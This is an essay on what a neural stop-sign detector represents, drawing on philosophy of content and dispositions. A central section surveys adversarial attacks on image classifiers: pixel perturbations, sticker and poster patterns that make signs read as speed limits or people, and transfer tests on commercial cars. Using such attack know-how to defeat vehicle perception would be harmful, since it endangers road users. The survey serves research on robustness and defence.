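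The knowledge rule doesn't easily settle the case either. "Unmarked stop sign" fits every blink and is more specific than "stop sign", so in principle a driver could learn more from it, but a driver who doesn't know about the yellow square can't learn that it is absent. What the light means when it is off matters more. If it means "no stop sign ahead", it misleads drivers at marked signs. Interpreting it as "no unmarked stop sign ahead" makes it always right, but then nobody can use it to decide whether to stop. Drivers who rely on the detector therefore have a good reason to prefer the first interpretation, even though it means the detector is sometimes wrong.

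### Copied weights and chance weights

Manufacturers install the same trained weights in many cars, so a theory on which only the original network detects stop signs would be useless. Most theories avoid this problem. On informational theories, Fodor's theory and Egan's theory, what matters is what the copy does in its surroundings, and it does the same as the original as long as the roads are similar. Teleosemantic theories can treat copying as a form of reproduction, so the copy inherits its function from the original, as a young frog's organs inherit theirs from its parents'. For Shea, design and the earlier training can give the copy its function.

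Cappelen and Dever discuss a network copied between Oslo and Austin. For anchoring to work in this case, a chain must connect the labelled photographs to the copy. The copy has never processed a training photograph, and unlike a person who picks up a name, it doesn't intend to preserve the reference. But the engineer who copies the file does intend the new device to do the same job. A weaker requirement would be that the copy has its weights because the original had them.

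The weights could also arise without training. A faulty program could fill a file with random numbers that happen to match all 273,000 or so weights of the trained network. With 32 bits per weight, this is as unlikely as correctly guessing about 8.7 million coin tosses in a row. The case is a version of Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact copy of a human being, with the same brain but none of the history.

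The chance network would blink at the same pictures as the trained one, so informational theories, Egan's account and Fodor's test all treat the two alike. On teleosemantic theories, the chance network has no functions, so its blinks represent nothing. Anchoring gives the same result, because no labelled photographs helped produce the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that supporters of teleological theories tend to accept that exact physical copies can differ in content. Landau and Keren report Shea's compromise, on which Swampman has no settled content at first but can acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. A chance network that never changed its weights could acquire content only through people testing it and keeping it because it worked.

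This case challenges the knowledge rule. Someone could try the chance network on a thousand photographs, find that it almost always blinks at stop signs, and install it in a car. The driver would then learn as much from its blinks as from those of the trained network, so a rule that maximises the interpreter's knowledge seems to give both the same content. Defenders of anchoring can reply that choosing the network for this job may itself make its blinks about stop signs, because the tester now has the labeller's role. Or they can reply that the driver may learn from the blinks as a forester learns a tree's age from its rings, which are good evidence even though nobody made them to represent anything.

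## How can small changes to an image defeat the detector?

The saboteur who trained a network to miss marked signs had to tamper with its training data, but an adversarial perturbation changes only the picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation of how this can work, starting from a single weighted sum.

### Many tiny changes that add up

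Suppose a detector computes its stop-sign score directly from the pixel values,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and its light blinks when s is above zero. To lower the score, someone can slightly reduce every input value that has a positive weight and slightly raise every value that has a negative one. If each value changes by e, the score falls by

e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

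A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Let these values run from 0 to 1, and let m be 0.01. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255. Changing every value by this one step shifts the score by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

A picture that scored +4 now scores about −1.9, and the light stays off. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of the image, since the file discards them.

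The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If each value moved one step up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel out. With weights that are all 0.01 in size, the typical shift would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than if every change pushed the same way. A detector can therefore work well on grainy photographs and still fail on a computed pattern that is just as faint.

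The shift also grows with the number of inputs. The small traffic-sign classifier has only 3,072 inputs, so with the same average weight, a one-step change would move a score by 0.12. But larger pictures aren't automatically more vulnerable, because a clear stop sign that covers more pixels can also start with a higher score. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), small perturbations are enough when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). Dividing the score by this length gives the distance from the picture to the boundary where the answer changes.

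The correct answer also has to stay the same. Painting over the whole sign would lower the score too, but the detector would then be right to report no stop sign. An adversarial perturbation exists where, in some direction, the classifier's boundary is close to the image and the true boundary is further away.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction given by the weights, raised the error rate to 99%. The change was visible, but people could still read the digits easily, and the pattern of shifts did not look related to 3s or 7s.

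### From a weighted sum to a deep network

The units in a deep network only take weighted sums and switch on or off. If a change to the picture is too small to switch any unit on or off, the stop-sign score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values. The weight of each pixel value is then the slope of the score, or how fast the score changes as that value changes.

Training calculates how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, and the same method can calculate how it changes with each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to shift every pixel value by the same amount, in whichever direction increased the loss. One deep network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Another, for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, misclassified 87%. In an example with GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, changing pixel values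 by about the smallest step an image file can record was enough to make it misclassify the image.

The success of such a crude method is good evidence that slopes matter, but weaker evidence that the network stays linear all the way from the original picture to the altered one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this with a program that finds every point on a straight line between two pictures where the network switches from one weighted sum to another. On several networks, lines in adversarial directions crossed many of these points, and more than lines in random directions did. So the slopes at the original picture show which way to change it, but they do not reliably predict the altered picture's score.

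Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist perturbations were closer to linear than ordinary ones, although Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that resistance would come from less linear models.

The linear account also doesn't explain why training produces slopes that let small pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, could in principle give the same answer for all images close to each training picture. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to do this.

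### Altered stop signs

Changing every pixel by one step requires access to the image file. Someone who alters a real sign controls only its surface, and a camera on a moving car would not pick up such faint changes. Alterations to real signs are therefore plainly visible, and count as small only because a person would still recognise the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifiers they attacked. They tested several designs, photographing each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For some designs they also filmed the sign while driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier misread the sign as a speed limit, the error they wanted.

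| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier trained on | Photographs | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster that looks like a faded sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | not given |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | German signs, with American stop signs added | 80% | 87.5% |

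The best-known figures, 100% and 84.8%, come from one sticker design and one small classifier. The classifier's confidence was often low. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, for example, it gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

The researchers also cropped every picture closely to the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier. When they cropped less exactly, the American classifier output "speed limit 45" in about 70% of cases, though it was still wrong in 90%.

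A car's camera captures whole scenes rather than cropped signs, so the car needs an object detector, a program that finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker experiments. Both found every altered sign in the published pictures, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

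Lu and colleagues suggest several reasons why the altered signs did not fool YOLO and Faster R-CNN. An object detector rarely places its boxes exactly, so the pattern keeps appearing in a different position within the box. The attacked classifiers received the sign at only 32 by 32 pixels, which may leave fewer pixels to change, and without the surrounding scene. But the patterns had also been computed for other networks. The result does not rule out other signs that could fool these detectors, and Lu and colleagues did not claim that object detectors are immune.

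In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) computed patterns specifically for Faster R-CNN. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters. They designed one sign to be detected as a person. Indoors, Faster R-CNN labelled it "person" from 13 of 15 positions. In a drive-by video of 405 frames, the network detected the altered sign as a stop sign in one frame, reported a person in 190 and found nothing in the other 214. It detected an ordinary stop sign beside the altered one in every frame.

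These signs had conspicuous patterns, and fainter versions worked much less well. The signs also worked mainly on the network for which Chen and colleagues had designed them. A third sign, meant only to stop the network from detecting a stop sign, succeeded against that network from 11 of the 15 positions. Of seven other object detectors, six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs. The "person" sign worked better on these detectors, one of which recognised it as a stop sign only once.

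Faster R-CNN recognised real stop signs with graffiti, stickers, snow or foreign words on them, with 99% confidence in three of four examples. Like random noise in the linear example, ordinary damage changes much of the picture but isn't aimed at the network's weak points.

### Cars on the market

Manufacturers don't publish their networks, so an attacker would have to compute a pattern on another network and hope that it also works on the car's. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well this works on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, for a total of five functions to attack. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used each to compute patterns on two publicly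 available networks.

That gave 30 combinations, and they tested each one in three drives. In 28 of them, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, both on the same car, the pattern hid the stop sign in all three runs. The patterns therefore succeeded 6.7% of the time overall, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for patterns carried over to other networks. The tests were in sunshine at 5 miles an hour, so they don't show how the cars would do at normal speeds or in rain.

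Wang and colleagues think memory may explain part of the gap. In one experiment, they showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. For such a car, one detection is enough, so an attack has to hide the sign whenever the car might detect it.

If a detector misses an altered sign in 84.8% of frames and checks ten independent frames, it will miss the sign in all ten about 19% of the time (0.848¹⁰). Real frames are not independent, since neighbouring ones look alike, so the true figure would be higher. Remembering detections across frames also makes false reports more likely. If a pattern on a wall looks like a stop sign in only 5% of frames, a car that checks ten independent frames and remembers any detection will report a sign about 40% of the time.

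However, memory cannot be the whole explanation. The car that missed stop signs was one of those that kept detected signs in memory. The other car that could detect stop signs had no such memory, yet none of the six patterns defeated it. Differences between the networks probably also matter, but it is hard to say how much with only two cars to compare.

StopSignDetector's network and its red light can differ in how easily they are fooled. If the light responds to each frame separately, it would flicker whenever the network misses a sign. If it stays on until the car has passed the sign, the driver would not see most of these misses, but any false alarm would last longer.

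### What happens to the units

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) studied how perturbations affect units that seem to detect objects. They made ten altered versions of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each designed to make three classifiers give the same wrong answer, such as "bird" for a picture with no birds. For each unit, they then compared the ordinary pictures that activated it most with the altered pictures that activated it most.

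One unit in the classifier VGG-16 seemed to detect bird heads, because bird heads appeared in the ordinary pictures that activated it most. The altered pictures that activated it most showed all kinds of objects, but the network misclassified most of them as birds. Altered pictures of birds, which the network misclassified as something else, did not activate the unit. Its activity matched the network's classification rather than what was in the picture. This pattern was strongest in units that had seemed most specialised on ordinary pictures.

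The network calculates its answer from the activity of its units, so a perturbation that changes the answer must change at least some of them. But it could have changed only units with no apparent meaning and left the bird-head unit as it was.

Bau and colleagues found that perturbations mostly affect the units an answer depends on. They altered a photograph of a ski resort so that their scene classifier called it a bedroom. The snow, mountain, house and tree units that mattered most for ski resorts became less active. Units that matched beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in parts of the picture that contained none of those things. Across 1,000 altered pictures, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important for the original class or the wrong one.

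In a later paper with the same title as the 2017 study, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) measured how common the problem is by applying the Network Dissection test to ordinary and altered pictures. The test compares a unit's active area with labelled objects. The share of units that matched an object fell from 34.6% to 6.4% in VGG-16, and from 33.8% to 6.1% in ResNet-18. In the older AlexNet it fell less, from 17.2% to 10.2%.

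The two groups describe similar findings differently. Bau and colleagues describe the units as object detectors that the attack fooled. In the 2017 study, Dong and colleagues conclude that the units only ever detected patches that help distinguish one class from another, not objects. The measurements are consistent with both descriptions, and choosing between them depends on what determines a unit's content.

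### Interference between features

Researchers still disagree about why networks are so vulnerable to small changes. One explanation is that the changes alter patterns that help predict the label but that people don't use. Another, which has gained support since 2025, is superposition, in which the directions that represent different features overlap.

Suppose that 200 features unrelated to stop signs each have a direction that overlaps slightly with the stop-sign direction, so that each feature lowers the stop-sign reading by 5% of that feature's strength. In an ordinary picture, only a few of them are active, and the effect is negligible. But a perturbation could activate all 200 at a tenth of full strength. Together they would lower the reading by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, which is enough to cancel out a stop sign at full strength. Small effects add up in the same way in the linear account,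 but there they come from pixels instead of features.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence. When the inner layer had fewer units than there were classes, the features had to overlap. The researchers calculated the most damaging perturbation from these overlaps, and it nearly matched the perturbations that a standard attack found, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, the network learned feature directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

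Overlaps can also explain why a perturbation made for one network sometimes fools another. Networks trained from different random weights on artificial data with little structure arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over. When certain features regularly occurred together in the data, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks carried over.

In image classifiers, the evidence is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and forced all the information through a narrow layer just before the output. A perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from how the network's representations of the classes overlapped. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units, but only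 0.16 when it had ten. The two-unit network classified only 59% of ordinary pictures correctly. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it causes the vulnerability in every case.

The small traffic-sign classifier has 128 units in its last inner layer and 43 classes, so it has room to keep the classes apart, but it may not use that room. Stevinson and colleagues trained other CIFAR-10 networks without a narrow layer but with increasing weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. The number of dimensions the networks effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Earlier layers may also have to represent many more features than there are classes.

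In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may even be the main cause of adversarial examples. In artificial networks with 100 features and 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training the networks to resist perturbations reduced superposition. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of it. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust versions of the network, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition.

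They also counted how many autoencoder features each picture activated. In the network's last stage, the average rose from 126 for ordinary pictures to 351 for pictures altered by a strong attack that works in many small steps. This increase fits the idea that many faint traces add up, but the autoencoders may also activate more features simply because altered pictures are unfamiliar to them. In addition, a weaker, one-step attack raised the average only to 128.

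### Defences and their cost

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data and keeps making new ones as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their digit network's error rate on altered pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. According to Gorton and Lewis, it was still the dominant defence in 2025. Other methods prove that no change below a certain size can alter the network's answer for a given picture.

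Adversarial training helps less on photographs. In the 2019 study by Dong and colleagues, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on altered ImageNet pictures from 4.4% to 27.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 66.3% to 54.0%. The training was also meant to keep units responding to the same things in altered pictures. In VGG-16, the share of units that matched an object in altered pictures rose from 6.4% to 17.4%, about half its level on ordinary pictures. In ResNet-18, the share hardly rose.

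If superposition is a major cause, some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a network whose features don't overlap has room for fewer of them. A network that resists faint changes to every pixel may also still be fooled by stickers, which change a small part of the picture a great deal. Chen and colleagues were unsure whether adversarial training would protect an object detector from conspicuous patterns like theirs.

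## Do these failures show that it never detected stop signs?

When stickers on a stop sign change a network's output, researchers say that the network has misclassified the sign. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever argue that the network responds to property S, the unknown structural property of images that fitted its training photographs. They conclude that if a few pieces of coloured tape can remove property S from a picture and leave the stop sign in place, perhaps nobody was ever entitled to treat the network as a reliable detector of stop signs.

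Cappelen and Dever aim this argument at people who think a theory of content is unnecessary. On the evidence view, a blink is evidence of a stop sign ahead, but it has no content. Wet pavement is evidence of rain in the same way, and people can learn from it without a theory of what pavements mean. The view is attractive for StopSignDetector because a driver only wants to know whether there is a sign ahead, and a reliable correlation between blinks and signs seems to be enough to tell them.

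### The argument from property S

The argument has six steps:

1. People sort the training photographs into two piles, stop signs and everything else, and training adjusts the network until it blinks for the stop-sign pile and stays dark for the other.
2. The trained network blinks at whatever has property S.
3. Its success in training therefore shows that property S fits the two piles. It shows nothing about pictures outside them.
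4. Many properties fit the two piles equally well and differ elsewhere, so property S may not go together with stop signs in general.
5. Adversarial perturbations show that the two do come apart. A stop sign with a little tape on it can lack property S, and something that is not a stop sign can have it.
6. So we may not assume that the network is a reliable stop-sign detector, or that its blink is good evidence of a stop sign.

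Cappelen and Dever add in a note that two networks trained on the same data can diverge. Suppose two networks start from different random weights and both learn to sort the training photographs perfectly, but one later blinks at a red octagonal tabletop and the other doesn't. They must be responding to different properties. Both properties fit the training photographs, so the sorted photographs alone did not determine which property either network responds to.

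The disagreement does not show that neither network detects stop signs. Two children who learn the word "dog" from the same picture book may disagree about a fox at dusk, and both can still be good at recognising dogs. The conclusion in step 6, that we may not assume the network is reliable, is also fairly weak, because someone could still find out whether it is. Step 5 establishes only that property S and stop signs need not occur together, not how often they occur separately on real roads.

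### Mistakes without content

The word "misclassify" causes trouble for the evidence view. A network can misclassify a picture only if its output puts the picture in some class, and an output that isn't about anything cannot do that. If a street-cleaning lorry wets the pavement, a person who concludes that it rained has made a mistake, but the pavement has not. Likewise, on the evidence view, a light that stays dark at a stop sign with stickers on it can mislead a driver, but the light itself is not wrong. Someone who holds this view and also says that the network misclassified the sign is treating the output as if it had content.

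Counting failures by comparing outputs with labels still depends on how the two are paired, and that pairing looks very much like an assignment of content. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, defines the accuracy of a classifier f as the probability that f(X) = Y, where X is a randomly drawn input and Y is its label. An engineer can check whether the output matches the label without asking what either is about, but somebody first has to decide which output goes with which label. If the perverse programmer paired the blink with the label "giraffe", the same network would fail on nearly every picture of a stop sign.

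On the evidence view, the blink only carries information, and Baker and colleagues point out that this gives no basis for saying it misrepresents anything. A theory of content can provide that basis. If the blink is about stop signs, the detector is wrong when the light stays dark at the stickered sign, just as a person who mistakes a horse for a dog is wrong but still thinking about dogs. The failure that looked like evidence against a stop-sign detector is then an ordinary detection error. A state can misrepresent only if it can keep its content while failing to match the world, so a theory that allows for misrepresentation cannot treat every failure as proof that the content was something else.

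### Misrepresentation or a different content

The failure is also consistent with the system never having detected stop signs. If the blink is about property S, the light correctly stayed dark, because the stickered sign lacked S. In their later paper on alien content, Cappelen and Dever take seriously the possibility that an AI system represents things no human word stands for. They imagine a system that searches hospital records, weather data and traffic records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It might find a real cause that cuts across "disease", "violence" and all our other categories.

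People could try to adopt such a content by introducing a word for it. Cappelen and Dever suggest "gloobish", for whatever feature a system picks out when its red light flashes. They distinguish two ways of doing this:

- The word could simply mean "has the feature that the system picks out when its light flashes". Anyone can introduce a word like that, but a driver who hears that the thing ahead is gloobish learns little more than that the light is flashing.
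- The word could take over the system's own content, so that "gloobish" names property S directly. That would be far more useful, but it requires the right kind of deference to the system. People normally defer to someone who knows more than they do, and a network may not know anything.

The network's behavior cannot settle which diagnosis is correct, because the network would blink at the same pictures under both. The choice is still not arbitrary. Cappelen and Dever discuss someone who claims that a pet rock means "it's snowing" because it has quartz crystals on its upper left side. The claim fails because the position of crystals is not the kind of fact that could give anything truth conditions. The case for property S is much stronger, because the network responds differently to pictures with and without it. But to show that the blink is about property S rather than stop signs, the argument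 would need a reason to prefer a property of the image to an object in the road, and it gives none.

### What a test on new pictures adds

Step 3 leaves out an important kind of evidence. Engineers judge a trained network partly by testing it on labelled pictures that they kept out of its training. Cappelen and Dever do not discuss these held-out pictures, which lie outside both piles.

Suppose StopSignDetector blinks at all 3,000 stop signs in a held-out test. If it really misses a share p of such signs, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. Setting this chance at 5% gives

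(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

A detector that missed more than about 1 sign in 1,000 would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. Testing on fewer pictures gives a higher bound. By the same calculation, the small traffic-sign classifier that recognised all 40 of its test stop signs could still miss about 7% of stop signs in general.

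A perfect score on stop signs doesn't measure false alarms, which need a separate test. Suppose the detector also doesn't blink for any of 3,000 pictures without a stop sign, so we can put its false-alarm rate at 0.1% or less. If 1 picture in 200 on a real drive contains a stop sign, and both error rates are as high as these bounds allow, about 83% of its blinks will be correct. A blink would then be strong evidence of a stop sign, and even stronger if the true error rates were lower.

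Grote and colleagues explain that such a result holds only if the test pictures are a random sample from the same source as the pictures the network will be given later, and nobody uses them to choose the network. Suppose an engineer tries 20 networks, each of which misses 1 stop sign in 1,000, and keeps one that gets a perfect score. If their errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The guarantee also applies only to the procedure before anyone draws the sample, so the sample actually drawn can still be unrepresentative by chance.

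The condition about the source is harder to meet. Grote and colleagues mention that many early symptoms of COVID-19 predicted the disease less well as the virus mutated. Road authorities could similarly change the design of their signs, or a manufacturer could sell the car in a country where the signs look different. A network can also learn a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in one collection of pictures but not elsewhere. Held-out pictures from the same collection will contain the same shortcut, so the network will pass the test by relying on it, as it did in training.

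Computed stickers are an extreme case. If 1 stop sign in a million had them, a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 0.3% chance of including one. We would learn almost nothing about such signs from the test, but they would also barely affect how often the detector fails on an ordinary drive. They could cause many more failures if an attacker chose which signs the car would see.

Held-out tests therefore repair part of the evidence view by replacing the assumption in step 6 with a measurement. They also limit how much two networks can disagree. If each misses at most 0.1% of ordinary stop signs, they disagree on at most 0.2% of them. But the measurement covers only one source of pictures, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for knowledge. Grote and colleagues report that Buijsman requires a process to be reliable only across circumstances similar to the actual one, as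 long as the range is wide enough to rule out an accidental success. Vandenburgh also requires the model to register the right features and to predict accurately in circumstances that did not arise. A driver on a sunny road could meet Buijsman's condition with a good test result, but meeting Vandenburgh's would require somebody to find out what property S is.

### A rival cause or a link in the chain?

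It is easy to move from "the network responds to property S" to "the network does not respond to stop signs", as if the two were rival explanations of the blink. But property S belongs to images, and a stop sign is a metal plate beside a road. On an ordinary drive, both are part of one causal chain:

stop sign → reflected light → image with property S → high stop-sign score → blink

Landau and Keren describe the same kind of chain, running from a dog through a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina to the brain activity of someone who sees the dog, and note that it is unclear why any one of these links should fix the content. Still, nobody concludes that people cannot see dogs because they have retinal images. *Making AI Intelligible* itself distinguishes what a system detects from why it detects it. Property S could explain why the network detects stop signs without being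 what the network detects.

Someone could object that property S does all the work. Once an image has property S, the network will blink whether or not a stop sign produced the image. In symbols,

P(blink | S and stop sign) = P(blink | S)

Any detector that works through an intermediate stage responds in the same way to things that are identical at that stage. An eye, for example, responds in the same way to any two things that produce exactly the same retinal image. If this showed that the network detects only property S, it would also show that people see only the images in their own eyes.

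In some cases, property S and the stop sign really are rival candidates for what the network detects. Grote and colleagues recount the well-known case of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. The snow happened to accompany the wolves, but they did not cause it. Similarly, if property S were a pattern that comes from road junctions, the stop sign would not be part of the causal chain that leads to the blink, and it would be much more accurate to call the network a junction detector.

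Researchers could test which possibility is right by erasing the sign from a picture of a junction, leaving everything else alone, and then pasting the sign into a picture of an open field. The sign is part of the causal chain that turns on the light if the light comes on only for the field, but not if it comes on only for the junction.

The sticker experiments provide some evidence of this kind. The researchers changed only the surface of the sign, and the classifier's answer changed, which would not have happened if the classifier had relied on the surrounding road. This is weaker evidence than it would be for a camera on a car, because the pictures showed little apart from the sign. Still, the result that step 5 uses to distinguish property S from stop signs also suggests that property S comes from the sign in unaltered pictures.

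Every such chain can break, and a break on one occasion doesn't show that there was no chain on the others. Fog breaks the chain between the sign and the camera, and stickers break it between the sign and property S.

### Does a detector keep its disposition when it fails?

When we call something a stop-sign detector, we are partly saying what it would do if a stop sign were in front of it. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. The simplest account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the Simple Conditional Analysis, is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. On this account, a detector that wouldn't blink at a stickered stop sign is not disposed to blink at it.

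The analysis has well-known counterexamples. A fragile glass in thick packing material would not break if someone struck it, but most people would say it is still fragile. The packing is a mask, which prevents the glass from showing its disposition without removing the disposition. A fink changes the disposition itself just as it is about to be triggered, like a device that makes a dead wire live whenever something is about to touch it. In David Lewis's example of a mimic, someone who hates styrofoam tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears one struck, so the dish would break if struck although it is not fragile.

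Mud on the camera lens would mask StopSignDetector's disposition to blink at stop signs. The detector would not blink while the lens was muddy, but it would work as well as before once someone wiped the lens. A broken detector can also mimic a working one, for example if a passenger switches on its light at every stop sign. If stickers were also a mask, the detector would still be disposed to blink at stop signs even while it missed the stickered one.

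But stickers work differently from mud or packing material. Packing absorbs the blow before it reaches the glass, and it would protect any glass. Stickers leave most of the sign in clear view, and a pattern that makes one network miss the sign often doesn't affect another. They work because of the network's own weights. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal to the object that has the disposition. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, adapts a suggestion by Sungho Choi and argues that dispositions can't have internal finks or antidotes (another word for masks). On this view, if the weights are the obstacle, the network isn't disposed to blink at those signs.

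Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis even for the packed glass. They hold that it is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not simply to break when struck. By the same reasoning, StopSignDetector is disposed to blink at stop signs without certain stickers. That is true, but the same defense would work for a bad detector. A device that misses half of all stop signs is disposed to blink at the ones it doesn't miss. Excluding every failure from the description would leave no difference between a good detector and a bad one.

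A better answer is to count cases. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* examines David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds. Manley and Wasserman imagine a sturdy concrete block that would break only if it fell on one corner with exactly the right angle and force. The block has an Achilles' heel, but it isn't fragile. A crystal glass that would break in every kind of fall except one very specific kind is still fragile.

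A detector that only carefully computed patterns can defeat is much like the crystal glass. In the simple detector that scores a picture with a single weighted sum, changing every input by one step turned the light off when all the changes lowered the score. If each input moves up or down at random instead, turning the light off requires a drop of more than 260 standard deviations, which happens in fewer than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ of these variants. So some variants of a picture can defeat the detector even though it blinks at practically all the others.

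Vetter raises a problem that applies to real cameras, where electrical noise might give a detector a 1% chance of missing any stop sign. If a type of case counted in the detector's favour only when the detector was certain to blink, no type would count, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. Vetter therefore argues for counting complete individual situations instead of types of situation. A held-out test does something similar when it counts the individual pictures on which a network succeeds.

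The proportion can also be higher or lower, so one glass can be more fragile than another, and one network can be a better stop-sign detector than another. The proportion required depends on the context. A network that is good enough to sort holiday photographs might not be good enough to control a car's brakes. The choice of which cases to count matters as much as the threshold. Stickered signs are a negligible share of the signs on ordinary roads, but an attacker needs only one failure and can reproduce it at will. A detector can therefore have the disposition and still be unsafe.

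This reply to step 6 concerns the network's reliability and doesn't help settle what the network represents, because a network disposed to blink at stop signs is also disposed to blink at red octagons and, trivially, at pictures with property S.

### How much mismatch each theory allows

The theories in the table allow some mismatch between content and functional profile, but not an unlimited amount. If no mismatch were allowed, a system could never misrepresent anything, and if there were no limit, even a toaster could count as a stop-sign detector.

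| Theory | How much mismatch it allows if the content is "stop sign" | Is the dark light at a stickered sign an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, strict | Any number of misses, but no false alarms under the background conditions | No clear standard of error |
| Informational, weak | Almost any amount, as long as a blink makes a stop sign more probable | No clear standard of error |
| Fodor | Any number of false alarms that depend on the response to stop signs | No, if the content turns out to be property S |
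| Millikan | A great deal, as long as the successes explain why the device is in use | Yes, if the car's braking fixes the function |
| Neander | Little, unless a part malfunctions | Depends on how finely we describe the pattern |
| Shea | Some, until feedback stabilises a different response | Yes |
| Shared-property anchoring | Little across the training cases, but no limit elsewhere | Unsettled |
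| Intended-property anchoring | A great deal, as long as training tied the blink to the labels | Yes |
| Egan | As much as leaves the gloss useful | Yes, under the gloss "stop sign" |

Misses and false alarms count very differently under the informational theories. The strict standard requires a stop sign to be present whenever the detector blinks, so a stickered sign that causes no blink doesn't violate it. A detector that blinked at only one stop sign in ten, and at nothing else, would meet the standard. But because of the stickered sign, an unlit light can no longer carry the information that there is no stop sign. In a classifier with many outputs, the same failure can also be a false alarm for a different sign, since the sticker experiments were designed to produce the answer "speed limit".

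Millikan's theory allows for far more false alarms. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is usually reacting to the wind. Its alarm can still be about predators, because the few times such alarms were correct explain why rabbits have them. Likewise, a detector could trigger braking for many things that are not stop signs and still be about stop signs, if its correct detections are what keep it in use.

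On Neander's theory, whether the network made an error depends on which pattern training selected it to respond to. If the pattern is a red octagon with white marks, the stickered sign still shows most of it, so the network was wrong to leave the light dark. If the pattern is property S, there was no error, because the sign lacks that property. The shared-property theory leaves the question open in a similar way, because the training photographs labelled "stop sign" all showed stop signs, but all of those signs were also free of computed stickers.

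Under Shea's theory, the computed stickers differ from the saboteur's yellow square, where training rewarded the network for missing marked signs. Nobody rewarded it for missing signs with computed stickers, and a labeller would have called those stop signs. The network therefore failed at the task that feedback had trained it to do.

The intended-property theory may attribute content too easily. After one training update, a network's answers are still close to random, but the labeller's intentions are already as clear as they will ever be. It would be odd to say that such a network makes thousands of mistakes about stop signs. A defender needs to require some minimum level of success before the labels determine any content, and the theory does not define that minimum.

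*Making AI Intelligible* also considers detectors that drift. Suppose a manufacturer keeps retraining StopSignDetector on its own answers, and it gradually starts to blink at no-entry signs as well. Anchoring gives us a reason to count the early cases as errors, because the original labels did not class no-entry signs as stop signs. But suppose it eventually blinks at as many no-entry signs as stop signs. A driver who takes the blink to mean "red road sign" is then always right, but one who still takes it to mean "stop sign" is right only half the time, and can hardly be said to know that there is a stop sign even when there is one.

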